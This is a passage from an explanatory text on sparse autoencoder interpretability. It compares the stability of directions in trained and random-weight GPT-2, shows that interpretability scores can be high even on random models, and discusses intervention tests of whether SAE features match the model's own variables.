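A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should give a different result on it than on a trained one. Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same SAE training to GPT-2 and to a copy with random weights. A large share of the directions from the trained model were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while most of those from the random copy were unstable.

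The stable directions in the trained model can't be due to chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with it. But stability alone is weak evidence that the directions are the true features, since PCA also returns the same directions on every run.

Interpretability scores did not separate the two models as well. SAEs trained on the random copy could still score highly on an automated test, and Heap and colleagues reported the same problem in 2025. This can happen because activations depend on the input even when the weights are random, so a direction can respond to one particular word, which makes it easy to describe. High scores on a trained model therefore don't show that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

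In GPT-2, stable directions tended to be easier to interpret, and they achieved perfect scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Explanations mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of unstable directions and 11 per cent of stable ones. However, Paulo and Belrose found many interpretable directions that appeared in only one of nine runs. A researcher who trains a single SAE would miss most of these.

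### Features of the activations and variables of the model

Even if an SAE recovered every feature in a layer's activations, the model might not compute with those features. An SAE learns to rebuild the whole activation, including any information that later layers don't use. A property of the text can therefore have a clear direction in the activations without affecting what the model writes.

A more powerful encoder could make this worse by extracting information that the transformer doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues cite this concern, which Bricken and colleagues raised in 2023, as one reason researchers prefer simple encoders. They reply that activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so there is little reason to expect a single linear step to decode them. They also point out that the decoder stays linear, so researchers can still add or remove a feature by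 moving the activation along one direction. These points are a good argument against requiring a simple encoder, but they don't show that the model uses what a more powerful encoder finds.

Researchers can test that by intervening on features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends checking that removing a feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses, that activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and that neither change affects other concepts. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) takes another approach, training SAEs to preserve the model's output rather than only its activations.

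Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments show that at least some SAE directions affect the model's predictions. They replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and removed some of the directions. Removing stable directions harmed predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although the unstable ones were less than half as active on average.

Interventions can also expose some wrong features. If an SAE's sport feature doesn't activate on tennis because of absorption, removing it would leave the model's behaviour on tennis unchanged, and a test that included tennis would show this. It is harder to tell whether a feature is one of the model's own variables. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately but the SAE has a single direction for "red triangle", removing that direction would affect what the model writes about red triangles and little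 else. The feature could pass all three checks even though the model has no such variable.

For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true features. Paulo and Belrose likewise describe them as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is difficult, but argue that a decomposition is much more useful if its parts are stable, because other researchers can then find and retest the same features.
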